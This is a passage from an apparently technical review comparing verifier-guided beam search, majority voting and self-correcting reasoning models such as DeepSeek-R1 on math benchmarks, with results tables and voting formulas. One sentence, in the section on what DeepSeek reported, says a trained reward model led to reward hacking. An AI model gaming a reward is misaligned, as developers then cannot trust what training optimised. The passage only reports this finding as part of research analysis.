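Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that guided search led at small budgets but fell behind at larger ones. They tested two 7-billion-parameter generators on GSM8K and MATH, using one kind of verifier that estimated prefix value and another that judged step correctness. In the main experiment, beam search tried eight next steps for each chain in the beam.

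They measured coverage, the share of problems on which at least one finished chain is right. In one comparison, beam search with a step verifier beat independent sampling by over 20 points when each produced a single finished chain. The lead was gone by 16 chains, and at 32 chains beam search was about 5 points behind. On MATH with a value verifier, independent sampling caught up at four chains and led by about 20 points at 32.

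The losses grew with difficulty. The table shows how far beam search's coverage was above or below that of independent sampling on MATH, using DeepSeekMath 7B and the value verifier. The "unfamiliar" row covers level 5 problems after training on only levels 1 to 4.

| Problems | 1 finished chain | 32 finished chains |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 points | −3.1 points |
| Level 3 | +21.3 points | −15.6 points |
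| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 points | −23.9 points |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 points | −32.8 points |

Yu and colleagues traced most of the failures to the verifier. They called a partial chain valid if at least one of several continuations from it reached the right answer. In 77 to 89% of failed searches, the beam contained valid candidates at some step but the verifier kept none. Sampling candidates in proportion to a function of their scores kept a valid candidate more often than taking the top ones. The improvement was 1.6 to 2.0 points on GSM8K and as much as 11.8 on unfamiliar problems, which supports the earlier case for sampling over taking the maximum.

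Independent samples tend to have higher coverage because they differ more from one another. Suppose a generator has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set. With 32 independent chains, at least one will be right on 97% of the problems, but someone still has to find it. Now suppose beam search produces 32 nearly identical chains, which are all right on 70% of the problems and all wrong on the rest. Its coverage is 70%, but any chain it returns is right 70% of the time. Coverage is the right measure when a program can check finished answers exactly, as with formal proofs. These results don't show that beam search is worse for a user who needs one answer and has no such check.

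However, Yu and colleagues matched budgets in a way that favours beam search. They counted finished chains, but beam search generates about eight steps for each step it keeps. When each method produces one finished chain, beam search therefore leads with about eight times the generation budget of independent sampling. With equal compute, independent sampling would overtake it earlier.

### Why the studies disagree

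| Study | Rival of guided search | What was roughly equal | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalal and colleagues | Single chain | Nothing | Accuracy |
| Yu and colleagues | Independent samples | Finished chains | Coverage |
| Cinquin and colleagues | Best-of-8 and voting | Nothing; most searches used more tokens | Accuracy |
| Fadeeva and colleagues | Voting and weighted voting over 25 chains | Generated tokens | Accuracy |

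Differences in the baseline explain much of the disagreement between results. Dalal and colleagues found a gain of up to 8.9 points when they compared a beam of four chains, which generates 16 candidates at every step, with a single unguided chain. Their experiment shows that the PRM's scores carry useful information, but it doesn't test whether beam search uses those scores better than a weighted vote over 16 finished chains would.

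The method of selecting the final answer also affects results. Cinquin and colleagues returned only the top chain from each beam, but in the five-benchmark comparison, taking a vote among the surviving chains greatly improved step-scored beam search.

Subject matter accounts for another part. Guided search did best on problems close to the verifier's training data and worst on unfamiliar ones. Cinquin and colleagues likewise found that scores tracked correctness less well outside the training sets. But their averages also include many easy benchmarks on which every good method scores above 90%, which leaves little room for differences between those methods.

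These results are compatible. Guiding decoding with a verifier can outperform voting if the verifier is reliable on unfinished chains, particularly when the generator rarely finds a correct solution on its own. If the verifier is reliable only on finished chains, weighted voting or best-of-N provides most of the benefit and is simpler.

### Models that check their own work

The main alternative to an outside verifier is now a generator that has learned to correct itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with known answers, fixed rules check each final answer, and training makes successful chains more likely. Over time, the model began to write longer chains in which it verifies results, backtracks and tries other approaches. The finished model runs without the verifier, which is used only during training.

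DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share the same base model, so comparing them shows how much this kind of training can achieve. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.2% of the problems with a single chain. A version trained from the base model with only reinforcement learning solved 77.9%, and the final R1 solved 79.8%.

Voting did not close such a gap for GPT-4o, an older model without this training. A vote over 64 samples raised its AIME score from 9.3% to 13.4%. On a larger set of 366 competition problems, GPT-4o solved 24.7% using an average of 711 tokens, and R1 solved 61.8% using 8,793. Voting over 16 GPT-4o samples hardly helped, even though it used more tokens than one R1 chain. Guo and colleagues argue that independent samples can't build on one another, while a long chain can return to an earlier mistake. However, the two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate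 the effect of self-correction.

Longer chains increase latency, unlike extra chains that run in parallel. At 50 tokens a second, an average R1 chain on those problems takes about three minutes. The hardest problems took more than 18,000 tokens, or over six minutes at the same speed.

#### What DeepSeek reported about verifiers and search

DeepSeek also tried process reward models and tree search early in the project and abandoned both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a later work that reconstructs how research projects developed, lists the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The team also found that a trained reward model leads to reward hacking and needs a retraining pipeline. For tree search, a central problem was the difficulty of training a value model accurate enough to guide the search.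 This difficulty kept the generator from improving itself through repeated search.

These objections are mainly about training, where a model has thousands of updates to learn a verifier's weaknesses, so they are weaker evidence against using a fixed verifier during decoding. Guo and colleagues themselves write that voting or tree search can complement R1's long chains, which sometimes get stuck in wrong lines of reasoning. They report a result only for voting, which raised R1's AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%. At least one of 64 chains was right on 90.0% of the 30 problems, so a perfect verifier choosing among those chains would have solved only one more problem than voting did.

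#### What outside guidance adds

A verifier helps less when the model corrects more of its own errors. In the recovery formula from earlier, a model with a 5% step error rate and a 20% recovery rate ends up on track 80% of the time in a long chain. A verifier that stops 70% of new errors, with no false alarms, raises this to 93%. If the model's own recovery rate is 50%, the same verifier raises it from 91% to 97%. Even these gains assume the verifier catches errors the model would not have found itself.

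The evidence described earlier suggests that dropping a reasoning model's weak chains early improves accuracy modestly at best, as does giving SAFE's written feedback to stronger generators. Neither experiment tested step-by-step selection against voting at equal compute on a strong reasoning model, which is the comparison a developer would most want. Guidance could still help with models' own errors, because in the planted-error experiments models recovered from these far less often than from planted ones.

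### A vote at every step

A system can also close the loop without a verifier, by voting on each step before moving to the next. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

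1. For each move, the system starts a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move.
2. The model returns the next move and the position that results.
3. The system discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. It keeps sampling replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. The winning position goes into the next prompt.

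The system completed the puzzle without an error.

Suppose each reply is right with probability p and all wrong replies agree, which is the worst case for a vote. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, then

P(the vote is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of a flawless run. For the 20-disk puzzle:

| Lead required | 0.1% of replies wrong | 1% of replies wrong |
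|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 0% | About 0% |
| 2 | 35% | About 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate by about 1,000 in the left column and 100 in the right, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. The small steps are essential because if each call had to produce 500 moves with a 1% error rate per move, two calls would rarely give the same full answer. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the total cost would then be about 150 times that of generating one move per call.

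The formula treats errors on repeated attempts as independent. In a test on 10,000 steps, two runs of the model never erred on the same step, but in the full run one move needed 18 rounds of voting. About 10% of replies over roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with around one in 1,000 of the shorter ones. Discarding long and badly formatted replies had little effect on the average error rate but reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

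Several features of this puzzle made voting unusually effective. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. The model needed only the current position and the previous move to determine the next move, so no call had to include earlier reasoning, and an earlier mistake could not influence the model through its context. Replies could also be compared by exact match. In ordinary reasoning, the steps aren't fixed in advance, and two good next steps may be completely different.

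Voting also fails when the model is usually wrong. If 40% of replies are right and the other 60% give the same wrong answer, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of choosing the right answer to 23%. When most samples share a misreading, extra votes make it more likely to win. A verifier that makes different mistakes could catch that error, and for this puzzle a short program could check every move exactly.
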